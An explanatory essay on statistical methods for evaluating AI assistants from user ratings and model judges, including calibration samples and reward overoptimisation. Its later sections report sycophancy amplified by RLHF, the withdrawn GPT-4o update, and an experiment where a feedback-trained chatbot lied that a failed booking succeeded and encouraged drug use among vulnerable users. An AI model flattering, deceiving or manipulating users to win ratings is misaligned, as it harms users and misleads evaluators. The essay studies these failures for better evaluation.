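The alternative is to predict who rates what from recorded facts, such as the user's age or whether the shop promoted the item. This needs no random sample, but it assumes that, given those facts, the user's opinion doesn't affect whether they rate. That assumption is false in the cooking example. If nothing on record distinguishes good dinners from poor ones, every dinner gets the same 8.2% chance of being rated and the average stays at 4.56. Schnabel and colleagues used this method on coat ratings from 290 online workers, and the error fell by less, from 1.20 to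 1.09.

Wrong estimates of these chances can also cause new errors. If the evaluator believes that users rate 6% of poor dinners when they actually rate 4%, the formula gives 3.90. A common variant, which divides by the sum of the weights instead of by $M$, gives 4.33. *Uncertainty Calibration for Counterfactual Propensity Estimation in Recommendation* (2023) reports that estimated chances are often miscalibrated (for example, users don't rate 10% of the items with an estimated chance of 10%) and that recalibrating them reduces the bias. But recalibration can't account for a cause that the estimates leave out, such as a friend's recommendation that affects both whether someone rates a film and how much they like it. *Balancing Unobserved Confounding with a Few Unbiased Ratings in Debiased Recommendations* (2023) addresses such causes by adding a small set of randomly collected ratings.

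Even knowing the correct chance that a user rates a dinner doesn't help much when that chance is tiny. If users rated 0.4% of the 300 poor dinners, one or two ratings would have to represent all of them. And if people who get food poisoning delete the app without rating, their chance of rating is zero, and no weighting can make up for their missing ratings.

### Randomly assigned songs

The Yahoo data come from one of the few studies to compare the ratings people choose to give with ratings of random items. *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption* (Marlin, Zemel and colleagues, 2012) reports a 2006 survey that asked users of Yahoo's internet radio service to rate ten songs each, drawn at random from 1,000. It compares the answers of 5,400 listeners with ratings the same people had given in ordinary use. Four and five stars were many times more common in the ordinary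 ratings. Listeners don't seem to have been stricter in the survey, because the two ratings agreed well in the cases, about 1,700 in all, where someone had rated the same song both ways.

About 65% of the listeners said that their opinion of a song affects whether they rate it. But 78% said they would "very often" rate a song they hated, compared with 94% for a song they loved and 37% for one they felt neutral about. Much of the shortage of low ratings therefore probably arose because listeners could steer the service towards music they liked and so heard few songs they hated.

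Similarly, a user whose bread failed twice may stop asking a cooking assistant for help with bread. Inverse weighting can estimate the average score over dinners the assistant helped with, but not over dinners the user would have wanted help with.

### Ratings that drift upwards

Weighting also takes each rating at face value, which is a problem if the meaning of a star changes over time. *Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2020) studied a large online labour market where employers hire people for remote jobs such as programming. Between 2007 and 2016, workers' average rating rose from 3.74 to 4.85 stars, and the share of five-star ratings rose from 33% to 85%.

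To test whether the workers had improved, Filippas and colleagues used a private question that the platform had started asking employers alongside the public rating. Private ratings fell while public ratings of the same jobs rose. Among employers who said privately that they would definitely not hire the worker again, 28% gave four or more stars in public. The written comments also suggest inflation. Employers who called the work "terrible" gave it 1.4 stars on average in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015. Using a model that predicted stars from the wording of early comments, Filippas and colleagues attribute more than half of the increase over six years to inflation. In the published version (2022), they report rising averages in all five online marketplaces they examined, though only one had enough data to separate inflation from real improvement.

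After ten months, the platform began to show future employers an average of each worker's private ratings. Workers still couldn't tell who had given which rating, but the private ratings started rising at once, while the tone of the comments barely changed. Employers therefore seem to have been protecting workers' prospects as well as avoiding angry replies.

Filippas and colleagues expect less inflation where ratings are less personal, as with products on Amazon, and a low rating can't harm a chatbot's career. Nobody has shown that ratings of AI agents inflate like this. But an evaluator who compares this year's assistant with last year's should run both versions in the same weeks if possible, because any drift in raters' standards could distort the comparison.

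### Correcting the average with a calibration sample

A random sample of exact judgments can correct for missing ratings, unequal steps between stars and drifting standards all at once, without modeling any of them. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues developed the general method in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023). For averages, it is the difference estimator, an old technique from survey sampling.

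Let $f$ be a prediction of a dinner's utility from its rating, and $u$ the utility according to an exact judgment. The evaluator has predictions for $N$ dinners and both numbers for a separate random sample of $n$. The estimate is the average prediction plus the average error of the predictions on the sample:

$$\hat{u} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i + \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} (u_j - f_j)$$

If the predictions are 0.3 too high on average, the right-hand term is about −0.3 and cancels the error. This works however bad the predictions are, as long as both sets of dinners are random draws from the same population and the evaluator didn't fit $f$ to the judgments used for the correction. To keep those judgments separate, the evaluator can fit $f$ on one part of the sample and measure its errors on another.

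The two averages come from different dinners, so their variances add:

$$\text{Var}(\hat{u}) = \frac{\text{Var}(f)}{N} + \frac{\text{Var}(u-f)}{n}$$

Suppose utility $u$ has a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.7 with its best straight-line prediction $f$. Then $\text{Var}(f) = 0.7^2 = 0.49$ and $\text{Var}(u-f) = 0.51$. The table shows the resulting standard errors and how many exact judgments would give the same precision without any ratings.

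| Ratings | Exact judgments | Standard error | Equivalent number of exact judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 0.071 | 200 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 0.055 | 329 |
| 10,000 | 200 | 0.051 | 385 |
| 1,000,000 | 200 | 0.050 | 392 |
| 10,000 | 800 | 0.026 | 1,457 |

Almost all of the reduction in variance from a million ratings comes from the first thousand. However many ratings there are, the variance can't fall below $0.51/n$, so adding ratings helps at most as much as having $1/0.51 = 1.96$ times as many exact judgments. To reduce the variance further, the evaluator needs more exact judgments or better predictions.

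That limit depends heavily on the correlation. It would be 5.3 times the sample size at a correlation of 0.9, but only 1.06 times at 0.24, the correlation between annotators' and users' ratings in the Alexa study. Rating noise and coarse steps both lower the correlation. Ratings are also less useful for evaluating a very good assistant, because so many dinners get five stars. If dinners have an average utility of 0 with a variance of 1, the invented user's stars have a correlation of about 0.68 with utility. If the average is 2, the correlation drops to 0.58 and the limit falls from 1.8 to 1.5.

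The scale of the predictions matters too. If raw stars have a standard deviation of 1.5 and a correlation of 0.7 with utility, then $\text{Var}(u-f) = 1.15$, which is worse than ignoring the ratings. Multiplying the predictions by the factor that minimises the variance, here about 0.47, brings the error variance back to 0.51. If the ratings turn out to be useless, the factor is close to zero and the estimate relies on the exact judgments alone.

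### Unrated dinners and rare disasters

The table assumes that every dinner has a rating. If only 16.7% do, as in the Alexa data, and the evaluator can only predict an average utility for the rest, the 200 exact judgments are worth about 218 instead of 385. If the sample were drawn only from rated dinners, the result would describe only the dinners people chose to rate. It would be better to use a signal that exists for every dinner, such as whether the user cooked the recipe again or a language model's score for the conversation.

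People can also decline to give an exact judgment. If a quarter of those asked don't answer, and their dinners fell short of the predictions by 0.2 more than everyone else's, the estimate is 0.05 too high. That error is as large as the standard error, and the calculated interval wouldn't account for it. It is often better to spend money for exact judgments on following up with people already in the sample than on adding new ones.

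Rare disasters are harder to handle. Suppose one dinner in 1,000 makes someone so ill that its utility is −100. These dinners lower the average by 0.1, about twice the standard error, but 82% of random samples of 200 dinners won't contain one. The evaluator can get exact judgments for every dinner that got a one-star rating or a complaint, plus a random sample of the rest, and weight each judgment by the inverse of its chance of selection. The evaluator sets these chances, so they don't need to be estimated. The method still misses users who fell ill and told nobody, unless the random sample includes them.

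### A separate sample for each agent

Using one sample to correct two agents' scores might save money, but it is risky. The earlier example of assistants A and B, where A gets more stars but B has the higher mean utility, shows why. Suppose the prediction is the number of stars minus 3.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean prediction | 0.93 | 0.72 |
| Mean error (utility minus prediction) | +0.07 | +0.53 |
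| Corrected separately | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| Corrected with a pooled error of +0.30 | 1.23 | 1.02 |

A pooled correction adds the same amount to both scores, so it cannot change their order. Even with the exact judgments, the evaluator would still pick the wrong assistant.

With 10,000 ratings and 200 exact judgments of each agent, and a correlation of 0.7, the standard error of the gap between two agents' estimated scores is $0.051 \times \sqrt{2} = 0.072$. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side, so it includes zero if the observed gap is below about 0.14. If the true gap is 0.14, the study has only about an even chance of detecting it. The true gap has to be about 0.20 for an 80% chance.

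To choose the sample size, the evaluator decides which gap $g$ is worth detecting. For an 80% chance of finding it, each agent's standard error can be at most $s = g/(2.8\sqrt{2})$, and rearranging the variance formula gives

$$n = \frac{\text{Var}(u-f)}{s^2 - \text{Var}(f)/N}$$

For a gap of 0.14, this comes to about 425 exact judgments per agent. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides an R package for this kind of planning.

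Testing both agents on the same tasks can reduce these numbers. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) compared machine translation systems on six datasets, using automatic scores as the predictions and human scores as the exact judgments. Giving the two systems different texts instead of the same ones increased the variance by an average of 11% to 167%, depending on the dataset. If the two cooking assistants' prediction errors on the same requests had a correlation of 0.5, the unresolved gap would shrink from 0.14 to about 0.10. Testing both agents on the same requests is practical for a chatbot's written answers, but less so for dinners.

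Gao and colleagues also warn about very small samples. In their simulations with heavy-tailed data, the standard test too often found differences that didn't exist when there were few human scores. A permutation test, which randomly flips the signs of the differences to see how large a gap chance could produce, was more reliable. But it detects fewer real differences, and it assumes that the differences are symmetric around their mean, an assumption that rare disasters would violate.

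### Correcting a model judge

The same corrections apply when a language model does the rating. Suppose the judge labels each answer good or bad. Its sensitivity $q_1$ is the share of truly good answers it calls good, and its specificity $q_0$ is the share of truly bad answers it calls bad. If the true share of good answers is $\theta$, the judge reports

$$p = q_1 \theta + (1 - q_0)(1 - \theta)$$

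With $q_1 = 0.9$ and $q_0 = 0.7$, an agent whose answers are good 50% of the time scores 60%, and one at 60% scores 66%. The judge flatters both and shrinks the gap. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend solving this equation for $\theta$:

$$\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

Sensitivity and specificity are estimated from a set of answers that people have labelled. Lee and colleagues prefer the formula to prediction-powered inference because it still works if the labelled answers are better or worse than the new ones. Suppose 75% of the labelled answers are good and the judge also reports 75%, so its average error on that set is zero. When it scores the agent whose true share is 50%, prediction-powered inference leaves the judge's 60% unchanged, while the formula returns 50%.

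This advantage depends on the judge making the same kinds of mistakes on every set of answers. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) tested whether that holds when two models share one labelled set. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered exam questions with known answers, and other language models judged whether their responses were right. The table shows Gemma's lead in percentage points when Mistral Large was the judge, with 95% intervals in brackets.

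| | Biology | Maths |
|---|---|---|
| True lead | +4.8 | +0.3 |
| Raw judge scores | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) |
| Formula with shared error rates | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) |
| Prediction-powered inference, separate samples | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) |

In biology, the judge was barely better than chance at telling Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones, but much better with Qwen's. The shared correction more than doubled the error in the raw scores, and its interval firmly supported the wrong model. Separate samples ranked the models correctly but exaggerated the gap, and the interval just missed the true value. In maths, the judge's quality didn't differ significantly between the two models, yet the shared correction still produced a false winner. Fiedler therefore treats a significant difference in judge quality as a warning,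 but doesn't treat the absence of one as permission to share a sample.

Gao and colleagues show that when both systems handle the same inputs and automatic scores are plentiful, using a corrected judge saves a share of human labels about equal to the square of the correlation between the human and automatic score differences. A correlation of 0.7 would save about half. The 95% intervals based only on the scores of one model judge, GEMBA, contained the true difference between two translation systems about 30% of the time. After correction, the intervals contained it close to 95% of the time and were still narrower than intervals based on human scores alone.

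Lee and colleagues' results on chatbots are less encouraging. They tried seven judges on votes from Chatbot Arena, and with all seven, their formula was less precise than averaging the same number of human labels. By their calculation, a judge that recognises good and bad answers equally well has to be right more than 85% of the time to beat human labels, even in the best case, where half the answers are good. GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark. In a large sample, prediction-powered inference with a well-chosen multiplier wouldn't be less precise than human labels alone, because it can give a poor judge almost no weight, but it wouldn't gain much from a poor judge either. Gao and colleagues also cite a 2025 paper by Dorner, Nastl and Hardt on evaluating frontier models, whose title includes the claim that a model judge "won't beat twice the data".

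### A protocol for two assistants

For the cooking assistants, the whole procedure might look like this.

1. Write down the target, such as what the user would pay the next day to have had one dinner instead of another, and the smallest gap worth detecting.
2. Assign users to the assistants at random and run both in the same weeks.
3. Collect about 50 exact judgments for each assistant as a pilot. Use them to fit the predictions and estimate $\text{Var}(u-f)$, then calculate the sample size.
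4. Draw a separate random sample from each assistant's dinners, including the unrated ones. Add every serious complaint, and record each dinner's chance of selection.
5. Ask for the exact judgments, remind people who don't answer, and count those who never do.
6. Calculate each assistant's corrected score, keeping the pilot judgments out of the correction. For the interval, resample whole users instead of single dinners, because one user's judgments tend to resemble each other.
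7. Compare the corrected scores with the averages of the exact judgments alone. The two should differ by no more than chance would explain, so a large difference usually points to a mistake in the sampling or the code.

The published report should let a reader repeat the correction. Fiedler asks evaluators to say whether a score is raw or corrected, whether the agents shared a calibration sample, how large the sample was and which sources of error the interval covers. For a model judge, he also asks for the judge's sensitivity and specificity for each agent. If the evaluation uses user ratings, the report should also give the response rates. The invented results below use predictions based on a model judge's reading of each conversation and the user's rating, where there is one. These predictions have a correlation of 0.7 with utility.

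| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Dinners | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Share rated by users | 17% | 16% |
| Average stars | 3.9 | 3.7 |
| Exact judgments received (requested) | 200 (250) | 200 (250) |
| Mean predicted utility | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| Mean error on the sample | +0.05 | +0.33 |
| Corrected mean utility | 0.95 | 1.07 |
| Standard error | 0.051 | 0.051 |

B now leads by 0.12, with a 95% interval from −0.02 to 0.26. The evaluator should therefore report that the comparison is unresolved and that A's extra 0.2 stars are not evidence that it serves people better. The interval does not account for the 50 people per assistant who never answered. B's lead would disappear if its missing judgments averaged 0.6 lower than the ones it received and A's missing judgments averaged the same as the ones it received. The evaluator would need about 590 exact judgments of each assistant to have an 80% chance of detecting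 a true gap of 0.12.

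## When the agent is trained on the ratings that score it

A corrected score describes an assistant as it was when the evaluator drew the sample. Suppose the developer of assistant A then trains it to earn more stars. Its average will probably rise, but the evaluator can no longer assume that a star means what it did before, because training rewards anything that earns stars, whether or not users benefit. AI researchers call it overoptimisation when further training raises a proxy but lowers the utility it stands for. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it.

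The easiest case to calculate is best-of-$n$ sampling, which needs no training. The agent drafts $n$ answers to a request, the proxy scores them, and the user gets the highest-scoring one.

### Lucky noise

Suppose an assistant drafts 100 recipes whose utilities follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. If it could pick by utility, the winner would on average be 2.51 above the mean. If it picks by a proxy that has a correlation of 0.7 with utility, the winner is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean on the proxy but only $0.7 \times 2.51 = 1.76$ above the mean in utility, because its high score is partly luck.

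Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule. If the proxy is utility $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, and both are normal with a mean of zero, then an output with proxy score $\hat{x}$ has an expected utility of

$$\hat{x} \cdot \frac{\text{Var}(X)}{\text{Var}(X) + \text{Var}(Z)}$$

With a correlation of 0.7, this fraction is 0.49. The winning recipe's proxy score is 3.58 in units of utility, which implies a utility of 1.76.

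If the proxy is a single user rating, averaging four independent ratings of each recipe would raise the correlation to 0.89 and the gain to 2.23. Asking new users to rate the winner would also show how good it is, because they wouldn't repeat the lucky score that helped it win. As with a model judge, repeating a reward model's score wouldn't remove its errors.

By this formula, utility always rises with the proxy score, so searching harder is wasteful but never harmful. Other kinds of noise can make it harmful. Suppose one recipe in 100 contains an odd phrase that makes the reward model score it above every normal recipe, regardless of its quality. The model's ranking accuracy on random pairs of recipes would fall only from 74.7% to 74.2%. But ten drafts have a 10% chance of including such a recipe, and 100 drafts have a 63% chance. The average gain in utility falls from 0.98 with ten drafts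 to 0.77 with 100. A reward model can therefore rank ordinary outputs well and still lead an agent that searches through many outputs to choose bad ones.

### A scale that runs out

Now suppose ratings have no noise, but 30% of recipes earn five stars. Picking the best of 100 drafts by stars means picking at random from about 30 five-star recipes. The average gain is 1.16, compared with 2.51 when picking by exact utility. Most of the drafts are wasted, because ten drafts already have a 97% chance of including a five-star recipe.

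Real ratings are both coarse and noisy. With the invented user's thresholds and noise, picking the best of 100 using a single star rating for each gains 1.11. Picking by the user's felt utility, which has the same noise but no thresholds, would gain 1.77.

The problem gets worse as the assistant improves, because each extra unit of utility earns fewer stars near the top of the scale. If 90% of its recipes already earn five stars without noise, the top-rated of 100 is only 0.20 better than average. The assistant would then learn very little more about cooking from training on stars.

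### Ratings that rise without utility

An agent can also get better ratings without serving anyone better. It can flatter users, for example by praising a menu that it should have criticised. It can also collect more of its ratings from lenient users. If half of an assistant's ratings come from the invented user and half from the lenient one described earlier, dinners with utility 0 average 3.24 stars. If the assistant learns to ask for ratings when mostly lenient users answer, so that they supply 80% of the ratings, that average rises to 3.38. The agent can also influence what users report, perhaps by telling them that a bland soup is the authentic version. The agent need not intend any of this, because training makes behaviour that earned high ratings more common.

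Unlike a coarse scale, this can lower utility, since the agent may give up accuracy or candour in exchange for stars. Researchers have mostly studied sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users or flatter them when they would be better served by something else. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training on human feedback makes it worse. In the idealised form of such training, the chance of giving answer $y$ to prompt $x$ becomes

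$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x) \, e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

where $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the original model, $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ is the strength of the training. Suppose a user believes that cooked rice is safe after a night on the counter, and 20% of the original model's answers agree. If agreeing answers earn a reward 1 higher than corrections, training at $\beta = 1$ raises the share that agree to 40%. At $\beta = 2$ it is 65%, and at $\beta = 3$ it is 83%.

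Shapira and colleagues prove a similar result for best-of-$n$ sampling. Under strong selection, the outcome depends on how common sycophantic answers are among those with the highest rewards, which average rewards can hide. Suppose 80% of answers correct the user and get a reward of 1. The other 20% agree with the user, and most of these get 0, but one in ten is charming enough to get 2. Agreement then gets a much lower average reward than correction. Picking the better of two answers cuts the share that agree to 7%, but picking the best of 100 raises it to 87%, because 100 answers usually include a charming one. A developer who checked for sycophancy only after light optimisation would wrongly conclude that optimisation reduces it.

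The proposed remedy is to penalise agreement just enough to keep sycophancy from rising above its original level. This requires recognising when a user's belief is false, which is easier for questions about food safety than for an argument between friends.

### Measuring overoptimisation

To measure how far a proxy can drift from its target, an experimenter needs both the proxy score and the target score throughout the optimisation. Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers in the network) in place of people, because collecting enough human judgments would have been too expensive. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels, then optimised GPT-3-style language models against the proxies using either best-of-$n$ sampling or reinforcement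 learning.

The gold score rose at first and then fell, even as the proxy score kept climbing. For best-of-$n$ sampling, the gold score closely followed

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to each proxy. This $\beta$ is different from the one in the rice example, which is the strength of training. The distance $d$ is the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much the distribution of answers has changed. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using samples of up to 1,000 answers and then confirmed that it held for up to 60,000.

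The formula implies that the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Best-of-$n$ sampling moves slowly because its divergence grows with the logarithm of $n$. If the peak came at 100 drafts, losing the whole gain would take about five million drafts. Reinforcement learning can move much further because each step starts from the policy that the previous step produced.

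Larger proxies trained on more labels gave higher gold scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons a proxy was hardly better than chance. Developers often penalise a policy for moving too far from its starting point, but in these experiments the penalty worked no better than stopping early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on the settings. They also calculate that, under some simplifying assumptions, periodically retraining the proxy on fresh feedback would reduce the decline in the gold score but not the loss from selecting for noise.

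The models are small by current standards, and the exact curves may not carry over to newer ones. A more important limit for an evaluator is that the gold model's labels were correct by definition. The experiment therefore shows how a reward model can fail to reproduce its raters' judgements, but not how ratings can misrepresent a user's utility. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this second source of overoptimisation.

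### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was too sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The other changes included better use of memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI called this an early assessment and gave no figures for each change's contribution, so it's unclear how much of the sycophancy came from training on the thumbs ratings.

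The episode is stronger evidence about evaluation. Before the release, OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users and compared it with the existing model on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. These users seemed to like it. The automated tests also looked good, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive results from users.

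Those results were much less independent than they seemed. OpenAI had used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings both to train the update and to evaluate it, in each case alongside other signals, so any behaviour that won undeserved approval would have improved both the training reward and the evaluation results. OpenAI has since said that it will add tests for sycophancy and let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when the metrics are good.

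### Do users reward sycophancy?

The largest recent experiments suggest that they often do. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being in a personal dilemma and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. The dilemmas came from posts on an online forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds.

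Participants rated the sycophantic replies 9 to 15% higher in quality. In two of the experiments, they were also 13% more likely to say they would come back with similar questions. But sycophancy made them more convinced they were right and 10 to 28% less willing to repair the relationship. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received endorsement.

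The effects were smallest in the live conversations, where harm from sycophancy is also hardest to establish because nobody had judged who was at fault in the conflicts. Some participants may have been right not to apologise. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral condition, because participants often took neutral replies as approval. Their results therefore show that people prefer endorsement to criticism, but not that they always prefer more endorsement.

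Other research suggests that people don't rate sycophantic replies highest. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) tested replies to personal and work conflicts at five levels, from critical to extremely sycophantic. Perceived quality rose from critical to neutral or affirmative replies, then fell when the replies became sycophantic. The fall was smaller in some personal conflicts.

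Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared four versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. One had no special instructions, one was instructed to be objective, one to be mildly sycophantic, and one to be strongly sycophantic. They measured each version's accuracy on factual questions while a simulated user kept pushing for a wrong answer. Separately, 200 people each discussed three policy topics, such as a four-day working week, with one version and rated it out of five.

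| Version | Accuracy under pressure | What the ratings showed |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | Least satisfying and least respectful |
| No special instructions | 59.6% | Highest average satisfaction, 4.41 against 3.76 for the objective version |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | No significant difference from the version with no instructions |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | No significant difference from the version with no instructions |

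A developer who trained on these ratings would have a reason to move away from the objective version. They would have no reason to make the ordinary version more sycophantic, but if it became so, they wouldn't see it in the ratings, even if accuracy under pressure fell by 51 points.

However, participants weren't rating the factual answers, and the policy questions had no right answers. The objective version may also have been colder in tone, and Naveed and Fain say they can't separate the effect of tone from that of disagreement. If tone explains the gap, a developer could make an accurate assistant more pleasant without making it less accurate. In a second study, 198 people each used one of the four versions to get feedback on emails they had written. A model judge scored the final emails about equally across versions, so sycophancy had no detectable effect on their quality.

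### Targeting a few users

Average ratings can also hide the fact that an agent treats some users much worse than others. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot from Meta, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by another language model. In each round, they trained it on the replies with especially good or bad ratings.

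In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a flight and the booking tool failed. Users couldn't see the failure, and they tended to give bad ratings if the chatbot admitted it. The chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk users out of the trip. In another setting, users asked a therapy chatbot about harmful habits such as drug use, and some gave good ratings when it encouraged the habit. The chatbot learned to encourage those users' habits, even when they made up only 2% of the population, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It identified those users from their descriptions, which in the main version included hints that the person was gullible, but the effect also appeared without such hints.

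Williams and colleagues tried two safeguards. Mixing in safety data, even up to 75% of the training data, had little effect on the harmful behaviour but improved the chatbot's scores on safety benchmarks. Removing conversations that another model judged harmful often helped, but in the booking task the chatbot replaced lies about the booking with subtler attempts to put users off, which are harder to detect. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no deterioration, and they showed none in the therapy setting when 2% of users were vulnerable.

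These experiments used simulated users, and the researchers built the vulnerability into the simulation. The results show what this kind of training can do if some users reward bad advice, but not how many such users there are or how often deployed chatbots exploit them. It is at least plausible that a few people do reward bad advice. A random sample of 200 users would include about four from a group that makes up 2% of the population, so an evaluator should read the worst cases individually.

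Paid annotators are less exposed to this problem, because the chatbot usually knows nothing about the person who will rate it. The chatbot can still learn tricks that work on annotators in general.

### Does a more accurate reward model produce better behaviour?

In Shang and colleagues' experiments, described earlier, a reward model's accuracy was only weakly related to the policy it produced, so an accurate reward model may not be enough for a developer who can't measure utility during training. Two other studies of this relationship appear to have conflicting results.

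In *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied chatbots that adapt to individual users. Retraining a chatbot for each user would be too expensive, so they used reward-guided decoding, in which a reward model influences each word the chatbot chooses. They tested whether methods with more accurate reward models were also better at giving a higher score to the user's preferred response during decoding. On one dataset, the rank correlation between the two measures (Kendall's tau) was between 0.08 and 0.31. If there are no ties, two randomly chosen methods rank in the same order on both measures 54 to 66% of the time.

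They then asked the chatbots to write titles for researchers' abstracts and compared them with the researchers' own titles. With a 7-billion-parameter chatbot, methods whose reward models differed by about 20 percentage points in accuracy scored almost the same on word overlap, between 45.9 and 46.0. Just showing the chatbot relevant examples of the user's earlier choices scored 48.9.

Frick, Li and colleagues, in *Preference Proxy Evaluations*, found a much stronger relationship. They had nine reward models pick the best and worst of about 16 answers that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave to each of 8,000 prompts. They trained a separate copy of Llama on each reward model's picks, then entered the copies in Chatbot Arena, where visitors cast 12,190 votes. A reward model's accuracy at predicting individual human preferences was the best predictor of its copy's final score. Accuracy in the reward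 model's weakest categories of prompt predicted the score better than its average accuracy did, with a correlation of up to 0.80. They suggest this is because training can exploit any weakness in the reward model.

With only nine reward models, the correlation of 0.80 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.3 to 0.96, and it was the highest of several calculated. Still, the data show that a reward model can be good for comparing agents but poor for training one. On hard prompts, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B ranked chatbots in almost the same order as people did, but it predicted individual preferences correctly only 57% of the time. An agent trained on its choices scored 1173 in the Arena, no better than the 1178 it scored before that training.

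The two studies can both be right because they put reward models to different uses. Frick and colleagues' models chose between complete answers from the original chatbot, which is close to what an accuracy test measures. Rezk and colleagues' models guided sentences that were still unfinished. Their study also measured success by word overlap, a crude measure of a good title, while Frick and colleagues used Arena votes, which are themselves a form of user approval. Frick and colleagues showed that accuracy at predicting votes leads to more votes, but more votes are weak evidence of utility if users vote for flattery. An evaluator can reject a reward model for low accuracy in some category, but high accuracy doesn't prove that the trained agent will be good.

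### The case for user feedback

Despite all this, developers have good reasons to keep using ratings from users. The people who asked the question know what they needed, whereas a paid annotator has to guess. User ratings also cover requests that no test designer would have thought of, cost the developer almost nothing to collect, and let a chatbot adapt to differences between users.

The large number of coarse ratings is especially valuable for finding rare faults, which a few hundred exact judgments will usually miss. If a bug ruins one answer in 10,000, a million thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings would include about 100 ratings of ruined answers, provided users rate those answers as often as others.

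A thumbs down is probably safer to rely on than a thumbs up. OpenAI still describes the thumbs signal as often useful, because a thumbs down usually means something went wrong. OpenAI was also monitoring user feedback, among other signals, when it recognised the problem with GPT-4o after its release. A developer can use complaints to find answers worth examining without training directly on the complaints. This avoids much of the risk, though it misses failures that users don't notice, such as the false booking.

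Training on something other than user ratings wouldn't remove the problem either. Annotators and model judges also make mistakes that the agent can learn to exploit, and even an exact measure becomes a target once the developer trains on it.

### Keeping a measure out of training

The most important check is therefore a measure that is not used in training. It should differ in kind from the training signal, because flattery would inflate new thumbs ratings just as it inflated the old ones. For the cooking assistant, the measure could be how much users would pay for the dinner or an expert's assessment of the recipe. The evaluator should also test for specific failures, such as whether the assistant abandons a correct answer when the user objects. These tests should include requests like those in the training data, since Williams and colleagues' general benchmarks missed behaviour that appeared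 only with certain users.

The developer also has to avoid using the measure to decide which version to keep. Suppose a developer trains 20 equally good versions, scores each with a standard error of 0.05 and releases the one with the highest score. On average, the winner will look about 0.09 better than it is, because choosing the highest score favors versions with lucky noise. The evaluator needs new judgments of the chosen version for the final report.

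An evaluator can get an early warning before training the agent. The agent drafts 1, 10 or 100 answers to each request in a set, the reward model picks one, and people give exact judgments of the picks. If the picks from 100 drafts are worse than those from 10, the reward model is unsafe to optimise that hard. A reward model that passes this test may still fail in training, because reinforcement learning can reach answers that the original model would almost never draft.

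### Watching the gap during training

During training, the evaluator can draw a calibration sample for each version of the agent and see how the correction changes. The invented results below are for an assistant whose developer is training it on star ratings. A formula fitted to the original version predicts utility from new user ratings.

| Version | Predicted utility | Mean error (exact minus predicted) | Corrected utility |
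|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.95 | −0.05 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 1.15 | −0.15 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1.30 | −0.35 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 1.40 | −0.60 | 0.80 |

With 200 exact judgments per version and a correlation of 0.7, the mean error has a standard error of about 0.05. The evaluator can tell at version 2 that ratings have become too generous, although utility is still rising. The fall in utility between versions 2 and 3 is smaller than its standard error of 0.07, so it would be hard to detect before version 4. The mean error gives an earlier warning than the utility score, but its growth isn't enough reason to stop training. Here the developer should go back to version 2, which has the highest utility despite its inflated ratings.

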